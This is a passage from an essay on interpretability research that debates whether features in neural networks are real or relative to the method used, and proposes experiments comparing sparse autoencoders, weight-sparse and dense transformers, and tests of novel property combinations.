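In a comment thread under his post, *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?*, Smith says the strong hypothesis is easy to contradict because it claims so much, but that people left the meaning of "feature" vague, which makes the hypothesis hard to disprove. An experiment can decide between these positions only if each side says beforehand which units it means and what would count as the same unit in another network.

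The most direct experiment would be to train several weight-sparse models and several dense ones separately on the same text, then fit linear maps between them. Gao and colleagues instead trained the sparse model together with the maps, which they call bridges. If the same units appeared in most of the sparse models, and changing the matching directions in the dense models had the same effects, that would be strong evidence that the models share features. If the units worked well in their own model but had no counterparts elsewhere, they would belong to that model alone. If only the subspaces matched, the discovery and definition views would each be partly right.

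A harder test would be to compare codebooks, weight-sparse transformers and the various SAEs, which make very different assumptions. If they all picked out largely the same properties of the same text, it would be hard to argue that features are relative to the method. If each produced a different list that passed its own tests, the case for relativism would be much stronger. The comparison would require applying the same tests to every design, whereas at present each has its own, as the opening table shows.

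Increasing the size of SAE dictionaries and the amount of training together would also help. If there is a fixed list of features, the overlap between runs should eventually rise. If it kept falling even with ample training, that would be strong evidence against the idea that large enough networks converge on the same units.

Testing a model on new combinations of familiar properties could distinguish between lists that fit the training data equally well. One could leave all large red squares out of a small model's training data and then see how it responds to one. The list of 30 values describes the model better if it responds to the object as large, red and square, while the list of whole objects is better if it responds as it would to the most similar object in its training data. The experiment would also work on a dense model, where no one has chosen the units in advance.

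None of these experiments could refute the pragmatic view, because a list of features that does better in them is also a better guide to what the model will do. The disagreement is about the case where two different lists predict the result of every experiment equally well. A pragmatist would say that there is nothing left to decide, while someone who believes in real features would say that one list may still be the right one, but could not show which by experiment.
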